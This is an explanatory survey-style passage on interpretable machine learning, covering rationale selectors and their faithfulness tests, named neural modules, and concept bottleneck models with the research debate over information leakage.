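A rationale consisting of one comma would look odd to a user, but a rationale can also look sensible and still hide the real reason for a classification. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a selector that classifies a text as negative because of the word "Iran", then passes the word "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor correctly treats "disappointed" as negative, so the user sees a sensible reason for the verdict and no sign of the prejudice behind it.

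*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) compares a rationale to the last hidden layer of an ordinary network. The final step uses that layer, but nobody would accept the layer as an explanation, because nobody knows how the network produced it. The comparison is a little harsh, since a reader can judge whether a phrase supports a verdict, but not whether a layer of unnamed numbers does. Still, the paper is right that the problem lies in the selector, which is as opaque as the classifier it was meant to explain.

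Some remedies change how much training rewards the selector for using a code. A method called 3PLAYER adds a predictor that works from the discarded words, and the selector is trained to leave nothing useful among them. Under the comma scheme, the selector discards nearly the whole review, so the added predictor would do well and the selector would be penalized. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) adds a rival selector trained to produce convincing "positive" rationales from negative reviews. Almost any review contains a comma, so the rival could easily copy the code.

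FRESH removes the incentive because its word scores come from a classifier that isn't trained to improve the later classifier's predictions. The later classifier could still learn accidental patterns in which words get high scores.

Jacovi and Goldberg's own proposal, which *This Reads Like That* (2023) summarises, reverses the order, so the model first classifies the full text and then builds up a rationale until those words alone produce the same prediction. The user no longer has a guarantee that the rest of the text had no effect, but does know that the model used the whole text and that the words shown would have been enough.

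### Two tests for a rationale

The two standard tests rerun the model on altered text. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted from the full text. Then

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)

sufficiency gap = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

Suppose a model gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive. Without the rationale, the probability drops to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.55. With the rationale alone, the probability is 0.85, a gap of 0.05 from the original. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and a small gap.

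The scores can mislead in either direction. If a review contains "excellent" twice and the rationale includes it once, deleting the rationale may change little, even though the model relied on that word. The comma scheme, by contrast, can score almost perfectly. With the comma, the predictor's probability for "positive" is 0.99. If the predictor relies on the full stop once the comma is removed, that probability falls to 0.01, giving a comprehensiveness of 0.98. The sufficiency gap is zero because the predictor receives only the rationale.

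Jethani and colleagues designed a check called EVAL-X to catch such codes. It uses a separate model that learns to predict the label from any subset of the input, not just from the selector's choices. This model has had no chance to learn the code, so its prediction from a lone comma should be close to a guess. It would probably still predict a negative label from "disappointed", because the word is a sign of a negative text regardless of how it was selected.

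Jain and colleagues also put people in the predictor's place, asking them to classify 100 texts from the rationales alone. On film reviews, people were right 92 per cent of the time with FRESH's passages, 88 per cent with passages from the jointly trained model and 84 per cent with random passages of the same length. The reviews averaged 728 words and the passages made up 30 per cent of them, and a reviewer's opinion probably shows in almost any 200 words. On harder questions about the content of a text, people scored 69 per cent with FRESH's passages, 65 per cent with random ones and only 57 per cent with those from the jointly trained model. People's success with a rationale is therefore weak evidence unless it is compared with their success on random text.

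### Modules with names

Designers can also divide a task among several small networks, each with a named job. Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency by Design*, built such a system for questions about computer-generated scenes of coloured blocks. Suppose somebody asks for the colour of a cube that stands to the right of a large metal sphere. A language network first turns the question into a chain of modules:

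1. Three Attention modules find the large things, then the metal ones among them, then the sphere. Each outputs a mask, a grid of numbers between 0 and 1 that are high where the right objects are.
2. A Relate module moves the mask to everything on the sphere's right.
3. Another Attention module narrows the mask to cubes.
4. A Query module extracts the colour, and a final classifier gives the answer.

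The modules that combine masks need no training. The And module takes the smaller of two values at each position, and the Or module takes the larger. An Attention module multiplies the image data by the mask it receives, so regions where the mask is zero do not contribute to its calculation. In some earlier module networks, the mask was optional and a network could learn to ignore it.

The system answered 99.1 per cent of the questions on CLEVR, the test set for these scenes, compared with 92.6 per cent for people. The researchers also checked whether the masks fell on the right objects. At first the masks had a recall of 0.86 but a precision of only 0.41, mostly because of faint values on the empty background. A penalty on unnecessary mask values and a finer grid raised precision to 0.98 and recall to 0.99. The researchers got the idea for the finer grid from looking at the masks, where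 the coarse grid had blurred a narrow gap between objects and the system had mistaken a cylinder for a sphere. These changes also raised accuracy on the questions from 98.7 to 99.1 per cent.

These scores come from scenes like those in training. In another experiment, Mascharka and colleagues trained the system on scenes where cubes were always grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders always red, green, purple or cyan. When they swapped the two sets of colours, accuracy fell from 98.8 to 75.4 per cent, and accuracy at identifying shapes fell from 90 to 22 per cent. The module named "cube" missed a cyan cube and put some weight on a brown cylinder. This fault was easy to see in the masks for the recoloured scenes, but nobody could have found it from the masks for the training scenes, where the module's name had seemed accurate. Further training on 3,000 images with the swapped colours raised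 accuracy on such scenes to 96.3 per cent.

Module names were much less reliable with photographs. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) studied modules that judge whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of pictures. For "All the dogs are black", the find module should mark every dog, the filter module should keep the black ones, and two count modules should give equal totals. Experts drew the boxes that each module should output for 536 examples. The researchers scored how well the modules' boxes matched the experts' from 0 to 1, but the highest score possible in practice was 0.89 because the system could choose only from boxes that another network had proposed.

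The most accurate module network judged 71.2 per cent of the sentences correctly, with a match of only 0.11. In one example, the find module's output was meaningless for most of the boxes, yet the count module correctly returned three. Training had rewarded only the final answer, and this count module had access to the image data, so it could learn to do the find module's job itself. Subramanian and colleagues replaced it with a simple counter that cannot access the image. The match rose to 0.28 and accuracy fell to 69.6 per cent.

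Information also leaked into the modules through the words they were given. The network's code for "llamas" included information from the rest of the sentence, such as "eating", so the find module apparently searched for llamas that were eating and marked none of the llamas in the picture. When the researchers hid the other words from the module and pretrained the find and filter modules on labelled objects, the match reached 0.47 and accuracy was 68.7 per cent. Even then, the average match was 0.71 for finding dogs but 0.05 for finding safety pins.

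A module's name is a hypothesis about what the module does. Limiting the module's inputs and training it on its own task make the name more accurate, but someone still has to test whether the name holds for each kind of object. Some later systems avoid learned modules by having a language model write a program that ordinary software runs.

### A language model that fills in a form

A language model can distinguish "currently employed" from "no longer employed", which a sum of word weights can't. A bank could have one read a letter from an applicant's employer and answer a fixed list of questions, such as whether the contract is permanent, how many months the applicant has worked there and whether the employer confirms her salary. The model would then pass the answers to a scorecard or a small decision tree.

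Suppose the letter says "She joined us in March on a twelve-month contract, which we expect to renew", and the scorecard subtracts 0.8 from the log-odds of default for a permanent contract. If the network wrongly answers "yes" to the question of whether the contract is permanent, the applicant's estimated odds of default are divided by about 2.2. The loan officer can see that answer and its weight, read the letter and overrule the network. The bank can also have staff fill in the form for a few hundred letters and count how often the network's answers differ from theirs on each question. Neither check is possible when a network turns the letter directly into a decision.

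The design guarantees that the letter affects the decision only through the answers on the form, but an answer could still depend on parts of the letter other than the relevant sentence. For example, the model might be more likely to answer "permanent" when the letterhead belongs to a famous company. The bank can test this by changing the letterhead and running the model again.

How much the scorecard explains also depends on the wording of the questions. If the bank's form asks "Does the applicant seem reliable?", the model can put its overall verdict into that one answer, and the scorecard no longer explains the decision. A question about the length of the contract leaves much less room for this. Training a model only to answer the bank's questions doesn't reward it for encoding a verdict in its answers, but also training it on which borrowers repaid does. Concept bottlenecks apply a similar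 idea within a single network, using a layer of named properties instead of a form.

### What the restrictions cost

The restrictions did not measurably reduce the eye-scan system's accuracy. De Fauw and colleagues also trained a single network to go directly from scan to referral, and both systems had an error rate of 5.5 per cent. On the coloured blocks, the module network scored 99.1 per cent, slightly better than the 98.9 per cent scored by the best rival without readable steps.

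The drop in performance from using rationales varies with the task. Jain and colleagues compared classifiers that saw the full text with the best versions of FRESH and of joint training. They reported F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Average length (words) | Share of text kept | Full text | FRESH | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a sentence | 17 | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
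| Topic of a news item | 30 | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Finding of a medical trial | 349 | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Sentiment of a film review | 728 | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Questions about a passage | 297 | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

FRESH loses the most performance on single sentences, where keeping a fifth of the text leaves three or four words and dropping a "not" can reverse the meaning. It loses almost no performance on long film reviews.

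Some tasks require reasoning that none of the modules designers have prepared can perform. Subramanian and colleagues had this problem with some questions about written passages, so they added a module that skips the steps and picks an answer directly from the passage. The F1 score rose from 60.8 to 63.5 out of 100, but the readable modules' outputs got worse because those modules received less training and the shared text-reading network learned to do more of the reasoning internally.

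The trade-off can be avoided. In a version of the system that also learned from example programs, extra training on the correct intermediate results made the modules' outputs much more accurate and left the score slightly higher, at 65.7 instead of 65.3. The extra training also helped the system answer unfamiliar questions. After training on questions about maximums, it scored 78.3 on questions about minimums, compared with 32.3 without the extra training. The researchers found no such benefit on photographs, where the least faithful network tended to generalise best.

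An intermediate result can also contain too little information for the decision. De Fauw and colleagues point out that their map allows only one label per point and may not contain all the information needed for some diagnoses. They suggest adding more labels, or continuous measurements such as the degree of inflammation. Each addition gives the second network more information, but it also increases the amount a doctor has to check.

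Other decisions are hard to check because the evidence isn't in any one place. A bank may want to know whether an applicant has debts beyond those she declared. A selector can display a suspicious payment to an undeclared lender, and the officer can check it in seconds. But if there is no such payment, no short extract can prove that, and the officer has to read every page of the bank statements or rely on the network's reading.

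## How does a concept bottleneck work?

A concept bottleneck is a network layer whose units stand for named properties, such as "bone spur" or "black wing". The final prediction has to pass through this layer. Researchers built such systems to recognise faces and animals in 2009, but ordinary networks soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues turned the idea into a general method in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They count the eye-scan system of De Fauw and colleagues, which uses a map of the retina, as a recent example.

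### Two functions and two losses

The network has two parts. An encoder g turns an input x, such as an X-ray, into k scores, one for each concept. A predictor f turns the scores into the final answer:

prediction = f(g(x))

To build a concept bottleneck, developers take an ordinary network, resize one of its layers to k units, one for each concept, and train each unit to match its concept. Every training example therefore needs a label for each concept as well as the right answer. After training, the network needs only the image.

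Training uses two penalties. The task loss measures how wrong the final answer is, and the concept loss measures how wrong the scores are. For a yes-or-no concept, the concept loss is −ln(score) if the concept is present and −ln(1 − score) if it is absent. When an X-ray shows a bone spur, a score of 0.9 gives a concept loss of 0.11, and a score of 0.2 gives 1.61. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining the penalties, and the choice affects what a score means.

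In *independent* training, g learns to predict the concepts from images, and f separately learns to predict the answer from concept labels that people supplied. In f's training data, a score of 1 therefore means that the annotators marked the concept as present. The disadvantage is that f is trained only on correct labels but receives g's imperfect scores when the two are used together.

In *sequential* training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's scores. The scores are the same as in independent training, but f adapts to the scores g tends to give. For example, if g rarely gives a real bone spur more than 0.7, f learns to treat 0.7 as strong evidence.

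In *joint* training, both parts learn together and minimise

total loss = task loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses)

The constant λ sets how much the concept losses count toward the total loss. Suppose a change to the bone-spur scores would raise the concept losses by 0.5 and lower the task loss by 0.1. If λ is 1, the total rises by 0.4, so training avoids the change. If λ is 0.01, the total falls by 0.095, so training makes the change even though the scores then match bone spurs less well. If λ is 0, the concept losses have no effect, so the unit named for bone spurs need not track them.

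### Knees and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. The first was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-ray observations of 4,172 patients. The ten concepts described features that radiologists use to assign the grade, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second was to identify which of 200 bird species appeared in each of 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The predictor f was a small three-layer network for the knees and a single linear layer for the birds.

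| Training | Knees: root-mean-square error in the grade | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network, no concept labels | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee X-rays. The sequential version matched the standard network after training on about a quarter of the data, probably because the concept labels trained it directly on the features that determine the grade. Every version was less accurate than the standard network on the bird photos, but joint training with λ set to 0.01 recovered most of the lost accuracy.

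The researchers trained a standard network and looked for the concepts afterwards by fitting a linear model to its internal activity. The linear model got 9.3 per cent of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 3.1 to 3.4 per cent for the bottlenecks. This approach also gave them no clear way to change one concept and see the effect on the answer.

### Correcting a concept

In a bottleneck, a person can overwrite a score and have f recompute the answer, which researchers call an intervention. Suppose that the predictor is linear:

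log-odds of severe arthritis = −4 + 3 × bone spur + 2.5 × joint narrowing

For one X-ray, the encoder gives bone spur a score of 0.2 and joint narrowing 0.8. The log-odds are −4 + 0.6 + 2.0 = −1.4, which is a probability of about 20 per cent. A radiologist sees an obvious bone spur and changes its score from 0.2 to 1. She can work out before making the change that it will add 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 to the log-odds, raising them to 1.0 and the probability to about 73 per cent.

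Like a scorecard's weights, the result describes the model rather than the patient. Koh and colleagues note that correcting a wrong swelling score could improve the prediction even if swelling doesn't cause arthritis.

To measure how much corrections help, the researchers had a program replace predicted concepts with the labels in the dataset. In the knee task, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The program always corrected the concepts in the same order, starting with those that had helped most on separate validation data. With all ten corrected, the independent model was the most accurate, as expected, since its predictor was trained on correct labels. A joint model with λ set to 0.01 got slightly worse when the program replaced its scores, because they no longer matched the concepts closely.

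Corrections also helped less when the researchers replaced the three-layer knee predictor with a linear one, and they couldn't explain why. This is a drawback for the design, since a linear predictor is easier to read.

The program corrected bird attributes in groups, so one correction set all the attributes for wing colour. It chose the groups at random, and accuracy improved substantially only after several corrections. In the sequential and joint models, f received unbounded scores rather than probabilities, so no number naturally meant "definitely present". The researchers used a value near the top of each score's usual range. A joint model that passed on probabilities responded better to corrections, but its error rate without them was 22.4 per cent instead of 19.9.

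Both experiments probably make the method look better than it is. The bird labels were noisy, so the researchers gave all birds of a species the attributes that most annotators had reported for it. The "corrected" wing colour therefore came from the species, which the model was supposed to identify. The researchers did skip body parts that were hidden in the photograph, but a person looking at a young bird with unusual plumage might enter something different. In the knee data, radiologists had assessed most of the concepts only in patients who had reached a certain grade of arthritis in at least one knee at some visit. The researchers entered zeros for everyone else, so a non-zero value also revealed something about the patient's grade.

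Koh and colleagues acknowledge that only careful studies with people could show that a radiologist and a bottleneck model together outperform either alone. Users will rarely check every concept, and Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues found that correcting only some concepts, even accurately, can make predictions worse (*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, 2026).

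### Where do the concepts come from?

People who know the subject can supply the concept labels, but their labels are expensive. The bird dataset came with 312 attributes for each photograph, or about 3.7 million labels. Each label came from a single crowdworker with no special knowledge of birds, and one might call a belly red where another called it reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues kept only the 112 attributes that were common enough after the majority vote. They note that labels can be cheaper in medicine, where a doctor may have to look at the image anyway. Even so, very few real-world datasets include concept labels, according to *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026).

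Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a concept bottleneck without human labels. For each class, they asked the language model GPT-3 to list the most important features for recognising it, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. A program then deleted phrases that were longer than 30 characters, nearly duplicated another phrase, were too close to a class name or matched few training images. The researchers used CLIP, a network trained on images and text, to score how well each remaining phrase fitted a picture. They trained each unit of the bottleneck to follow CLIP's scores for one phrase and dropped the units that followed them poorly.

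The proposed concepts are often reasonable. *Language in a Bottle* (2022) used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, to compare GPT-3's concepts with descriptions from WordNet and Wikipedia. GPT-3's concepts gave better accuracy with one training image per class and were, on average, less than one per cent behind with more. Later researchers have used similar methods with newer language models, including for chest X-rays in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025).

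A language model can also propose concepts that no image could show, such as "warm to the touch", which appeared in one list for photographs of skin lesions. Labels from networks that match images with text are often wrong. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, propose a compromise in which experts label a small share of the images and a statistical method estimates the concepts in every other image from the most similar labelled images. The resulting concepts were more accurate than those from automatic labels alone, even when experts had labelled only 1 per cent of the data.

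A third approach starts from what a trained network has already learned. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, a project at MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan, turned an existing image classifier into a bottleneck in four steps:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs the classifier's internal activity using only a few active units at a time. Each unit then tends to respond to one recognisable feature.
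2. They gave the language model GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activated a unit and ten that didn't, and asked it to name the feature.
3. GPT-4.1 marked the named concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images.
4. They trained a bottleneck on these labels, followed by a linear predictor with few non-zero weights.

The autoencoder's units don't serve directly as the bottleneck because their names might be wrong, as with named modules. Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or about $44 for the 278 bird concepts and $424 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts.

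These are the results on the bird photographs. The standard networks differ, so the useful comparison is within each row.

| Source of concepts | Cost of labels | Standard network | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Koh and colleagues, joint training) | about 3.7 million human labels | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| GPT-3, with scores from CLIP (Oikarinen and colleagues) | no human labels | 76.7% | 74.3% |
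| The network's own features, with labels from GPT-4.1 (De Santis and colleagues) | about $44 | 76.7% | 73.7% |

Accuracy falls by a similar amount in all three cases, between 2.4 and 3.0 percentage points, but the decisions are not equally easy to read. Oikarinen and colleagues allowed 25 to 35 non-zero weights for each species. De Santis and colleagues compared methods under a stricter limit, adjusting each predictor until about five concepts, on average, accounted for at least 95 per cent of the total contribution to a class's score. Under that limit, the accuracy of the method that used GPT-3's concepts fell to 58.1 per cent. The limit is an average, although MIT News' *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* (March 2026) describes it as a maximum of five concepts per prediction.

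With the same limit, the model using the extracted concepts scored 72.2 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 76.2 for the original network, and 72.8 per cent on skin lesions, compared with 79.4. De Santis told MIT News that black-box models "still outperform ours". The 6.6-point loss on skin lesions matters most, because medicine is where people most want to inspect decisions.

Automatic labels also make the concepts harder to verify. De Santis and colleagues' bird concepts had an AUC of 0.90, which means that an image labelled with a concept usually got a higher score for it than an image without that label. But GPT-4.1 supplied the labels for both training and testing. If it misapplied a term for a type of skin lesion, the bottleneck could learn the same error and still score well.

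### When the list of concepts is incomplete

A predictor that receives only concept scores must give the same answer to any two images with the same scores. If two species differ only in a feature missing from the concept list, the predictor can't tell them apart, whatever its weights. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of classifying reptiles without a concept for scales.

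*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) describes a harder case, built from photographs of celebrities, with six yes-or-no concepts and 256 classes. Six yes-or-no answers have only 2⁶ = 64 combinations. If the classes were equally common, a predictor given only those answers could be right at most 25 per cent of the time, even if every answer was correct.

In practice, the scores are decimals, so they can carry more information than a yes or no. Researchers call it leakage when the extra information goes beyond what the concept's name covers. Leakage helps explain why independently trained bottlenecks, which limit it, lost more accuracy than other types when Espinosa Zarlenga shortened the list of bird attributes.

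Some designers add a residual channel, an unlabelled path from the image to the predictor. With a linear predictor, the calculation becomes

log-odds = constant + Σ (weight × concept score) + r(x)

where r(x) is whatever the extra path contributes. This can restore the lost accuracy, but a reader can no longer account for the whole answer. It also weakens corrections. Suppose that a radiologist changes the bone-spur score from 1 to 0 because the apparent spur is a flaw in the image. The concept's contribution disappears, but r(x) may still include evidence from the same flaw. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested models with such a path, correcting concepts had little effect on accuracy.

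They proposed concept embeddings instead, which give each concept more room. For every image, the network computes two lists of numbers for each concept, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", and a probability p that the concept is present. The predictor receives the mixture

v = p × v⁺ + (1 − p) × v⁻

Suppose that for one image v⁺ is (2, 1), v⁻ is (−1, 0) and p is 0.1. The mixture is (−0.7, 0.1). If a user marks the concept as present, p becomes 1 and the predictor receives (2, 1). During training, the researchers replaced a random quarter of the probabilities with the true labels, so that the predictor learned to respond to corrections.

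The embeddings matched or beat standard networks in accuracy, including on the celebrity photographs, and corrections improved accuracy further. The researchers conclude that their design doesn't have to trade accuracy against interpretability, but that depends on how one measures interpretability. Their score measures whether images with similar embeddings share the same concept label, not whether a person can read the final calculation, which has become harder. In an ordinary bottleneck with a linear predictor, "bone spur present" adds the same amount to the output for every patient. With embeddings, v⁺ differs from one X-ray to the next, and its individual numbers have no names.

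The models also tolerated a few wrong corrections better than ordinary bottlenecks did. The researchers suggest that the embedding for the wrong answer still contains useful information about the class. If so, the embedding contains more information than its concept's name indicates.

### The part that remains unreadable

With a linear predictor and no extra path, the last step of a concept bottleneck is a scorecard, although it can be a long one. The bird model has 22,400 weights, one for each combination of its 112 concepts and 200 species. To see why it chose a raven over a crow, a reader needs only the 224 weights for those two species and the bird's 112 concept scores. The knee model can't be read this way because its three-layer predictor is itself a small deep network, although it has only ten named inputs.

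A concept bottleneck differs from an ordinary scorecard mainly in its inputs. A bank can count an applicant's missed payments from its records, but a deep network produces the score for "black wing" from pixels. De Santis and colleagues say that concept prediction "remains a black-box" in all models of this type. Developers can compare the scores with labels on new images, but high accuracy doesn't show which features of the image the network used.

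Koh and colleagues cut birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In training, each species always appeared against one type of scene, such as a forest path. For the test, they changed which scene went with each species. The standard network misidentified 62.7 per cent of the birds, and the bottlenecks misidentified 48.2 to 49.6 per cent. The bottlenecks did better because several species share each attribute, so no single background goes with "black wing". But they also got about 7 per cent of the attributes wrong, roughly twice the rate on the ordinary photographs, so the encoder was probably still using the background to judge the bird.

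In one example from De Santis and colleagues, their model misclassified a skin lesion as basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The display of contributions showed that the error came from a concept called "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", which the model had wrongly detected. Setting that concept's score to zero corrected the classification. A dermatologist could have found and fixed the mistake in the same way, but could not have learned from the model why it had detected the nests.

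## Do the displayed concepts mean only what their names say?

Because of leakage, the score for "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" may also carry information about some other part of the image. A dermatologist who sees a high score will assume that it measures only the nests. If the predictor uses the other information, the display will still show its effect as coming from the nests. Researchers disagree about how much harm this does.

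### Two black wings

Suppose a bottleneck gives "wing is black" a score of 0.97 for most ravens and 0.91 for most crows. A user reads both scores as "the wing is black", which is true of both species. The predictor can still use the difference:

log-odds of raven over crow = 50 × (score − 0.94)

A score of 0.97 gives log-odds of 1.5, or an 82 per cent chance of a raven. A score of 0.91 gives −1.5, or 18 per cent. The display attributes the choice to wing colour, although the two birds' wings are the same colour. The encoder might have responded to the raven's thicker beak by raising the wing score slightly. The small difference in wing scores would then encode beak thickness, much as the comma encoded a positive hotel review.

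Suppose a user looks at a crow, agrees that its wing is black and sets the score to 1. The log-odds rise to 3, which gives a 95 per cent probability that the crow is a raven, so the model's answer is now wrong when it had been right before the user entered a true statement.

Researchers define leakage with mutual information, written I(A; B). It measures how much learning A reduces uncertainty about B on average, and is zero if A gives no information about B. If half of the photographs show ravens and half show crows, the uncertainty about the species is one bit, the same as for a coin toss. Knowing that the wing is black removes none of this uncertainty, because both species have black wings. But if the score is always 0.97 for ravens and always 0.91 for crows, knowing the score removes the whole bit.

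Let Cᵢ be the true value of a concept, Ĉᵢ the model's score for it and Y the label. Task leakage occurs when

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

so that the score carries more information about the label than the true concept does. Leakage between concepts occurs when

I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

so that the score for one concept carries more information about a second concept than the true value of the first does. The right-hand side need not be zero. Birds with black wings often have black tails, so an honest wing score gives some information about the tail, and only the excess counts as leakage.

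Because scores are continuous, researchers can only estimate these quantities. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose a measure for each kind of leakage. They report that these measures predict a model's response to corrections better than earlier ones did.

### A concept that should have been useless

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found leakage by cutting the list of knee concepts from ten to one and training a separate model for each concept. A predictor that received only the true value of the tenth concept predicted the arthritis grade with an error of 0.80. A jointly trained bottleneck with a single unit for that concept had an error of 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 reached with all ten concepts. The single unit must have carried a good deal of information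 about the grade itself.

Sequential training, in which the encoder never learns from the grades, gave an error of 0.75, much closer to the result for the true concept. But across the ten concepts, the sequential models always did at least as well as the true values, and usually slightly better, which hints that leakage can occur without joint training.

Margeloiu and colleagues also mapped which pixels affected the scores for bird concepts. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the legs. The researchers concede that their mapping methods may not suit bottlenecks, but the result is plausible because every bird of a species has the same attribute labels in this dataset. An encoder that recognises a cardinal by its crest can therefore give the right leg colour without using the legs.

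Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage can occur even when the encoder learns nothing about the final task. They took pictures of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained an encoder on the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the right answer to both was "no" for every picture. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor to separate odd digits from even ones using only the encoder's two scores. Half the digits were odd, so a predictor given the true concepts could only have guessed, but the predictor given the scores was right 69 per cent of the time.

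The scores varied from picture to picture even though the right answer was the same for every picture. They roughly tracked each picture's position along the direction in which the pictures differed most, and that position is enough to predict odd or even with 86 per cent accuracy.

Even when each score is rounded to yes or no, a long list of answers can carry unintended information. Mahinpei and colleagues created meaningless concepts by dividing the space of possible images at random and labelling everything on one side "true". With ten of these concepts, the yes-or-no answers predicted whether an image showed an odd or even number with 73 per cent accuracy, and the unrounded scores did so with 83 per cent. With 100 concepts, the accuracies rose to 78 and 92 per cent.

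Another of their experiments left out a concept that the task needed. The label was "yes" if at least two of three independent hidden numbers were positive, but the named concepts covered only the first two. The label depends on the third number whenever the first two have different signs, so a predictor given only the two true concepts can be right at most 75 per cent of the time. A jointly trained bottleneck with two units exceeded 90 per cent because both units had encoded information about the third number. The researchers then added an unnamed unit to see whether it would represent the missing concept. It didn't do so consistently, and the named units still leaked information.

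Leakage also affects what people can learn from a model's weights. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that a score for "increased tremors" might predict Parkinson's disease well even if tremors and the disease are not strongly related in the data.

### Was there ever a bottleneck?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the problem lies in the usual training objective itself. The concept loss rewards each unit for matching its concept, but no part of the loss penalises a unit for carrying other information. In the extreme case, one unit could encode the entire image and still satisfy the concept loss.

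To measure leakage, the researchers left some known properties off the concept list. They trained small networks to guess an unlisted property, first from the true concepts alone and then from the true concepts and the scores together. Leakage is the improvement as a share of the total uncertainty about the property. On artificial scenes of coloured shapes, adding an ordinary bottleneck's scores removed 20.6 per cent of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation, a property irrelevant to the task.

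The remedy adds a penalty that pulls each unit towards a fixed value, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. In the bird example, training would push the wing scores of ravens and crows towards the same number. The model also adds random noise to each unit, which blurs any small difference that remains. The table compares an ordinary bottleneck with the strongest version of the penalty. Leakage here means unlisted properties that are relevant to the task.

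| Images | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, strongest penalty | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple objects (MPI3D) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Coloured shapes (Shapes3D) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals (AwA2) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

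Almudévar and colleagues argue that the fall in accuracy isn't a defect, because it shows how much the ordinary model relied on properties outside the list. That is reasonable as a diagnosis, but few people would want to use a model that is right a quarter of the time. On the small photographs, the penalty lowered accuracy by 3.3 points and removed almost none of the leakage.

On the coloured shapes, a lighter penalty cut measured leakage to 2.5 per cent and kept accuracy at 100 per cent. A rival design that first turns the scores into yes-or-no answers reached only 29.7 per cent accuracy on the same task, so the lightly penalised scores must have carried information about the shape that this measure of leakage missed.

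### The case for leaving some leakage in

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) treats extra information about the label as potentially useful if designers control it, but extra information about other concepts as always undesirable. In 2026 Espinosa Zarlenga went further and argued that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake.

Models lose accuracy when their concept list is incomplete, meaning that the image still adds information about the label once all the concepts are known. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real lists are almost always incomplete, because nobody can foresee every property a task will need. On this view, designers have to let the missing information through somewhere, so they should try to control where it goes.

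Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first, *sufficiency*, requires the leaked part to carry all the information about the label that the concepts lack. The second, *localisation*, requires the information about each named concept to sit in the part that changes when a user corrects it. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × concept losses + μ × (task loss with every concept corrected)

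The last term measures how well the predictor does when the true labels replace all the concept scores. The constant μ sets the term's weight.

The main experiment used only 22 bird attributes, from 7 of the dataset's 28 groups, and a residual channel with 500 unnamed units. This model identified 73.3 per cent of the birds, while an independently trained bottleneck with the same 22 attributes and no channel identified 47.6 per cent. Both predicted the concepts with an AUC of about 0.94. With the new term, correcting concepts helped a model with such a large channel, which it had not done before.

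Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. The two models shared 4.31 of the five on average. Two bottlenecks without a channel, trained from different random starting points, shared 4.45, and the overlap dropped to 2.01 when the leaky model was trained without the new term. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why people who call the bottleneck without a channel interpretable shouldn't say the same of the leaky one.

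Many small weights can outweigh a few large ones. If five named concepts each add 2 points to a species' score and 500 unnamed units each add 0.05, the concepts contribute 10 points and the units contribute 25. The accuracy figures also suggest that the unnamed units mattered a great deal, because the leaky model was right and the other model was wrong on at least a quarter of the photographs.

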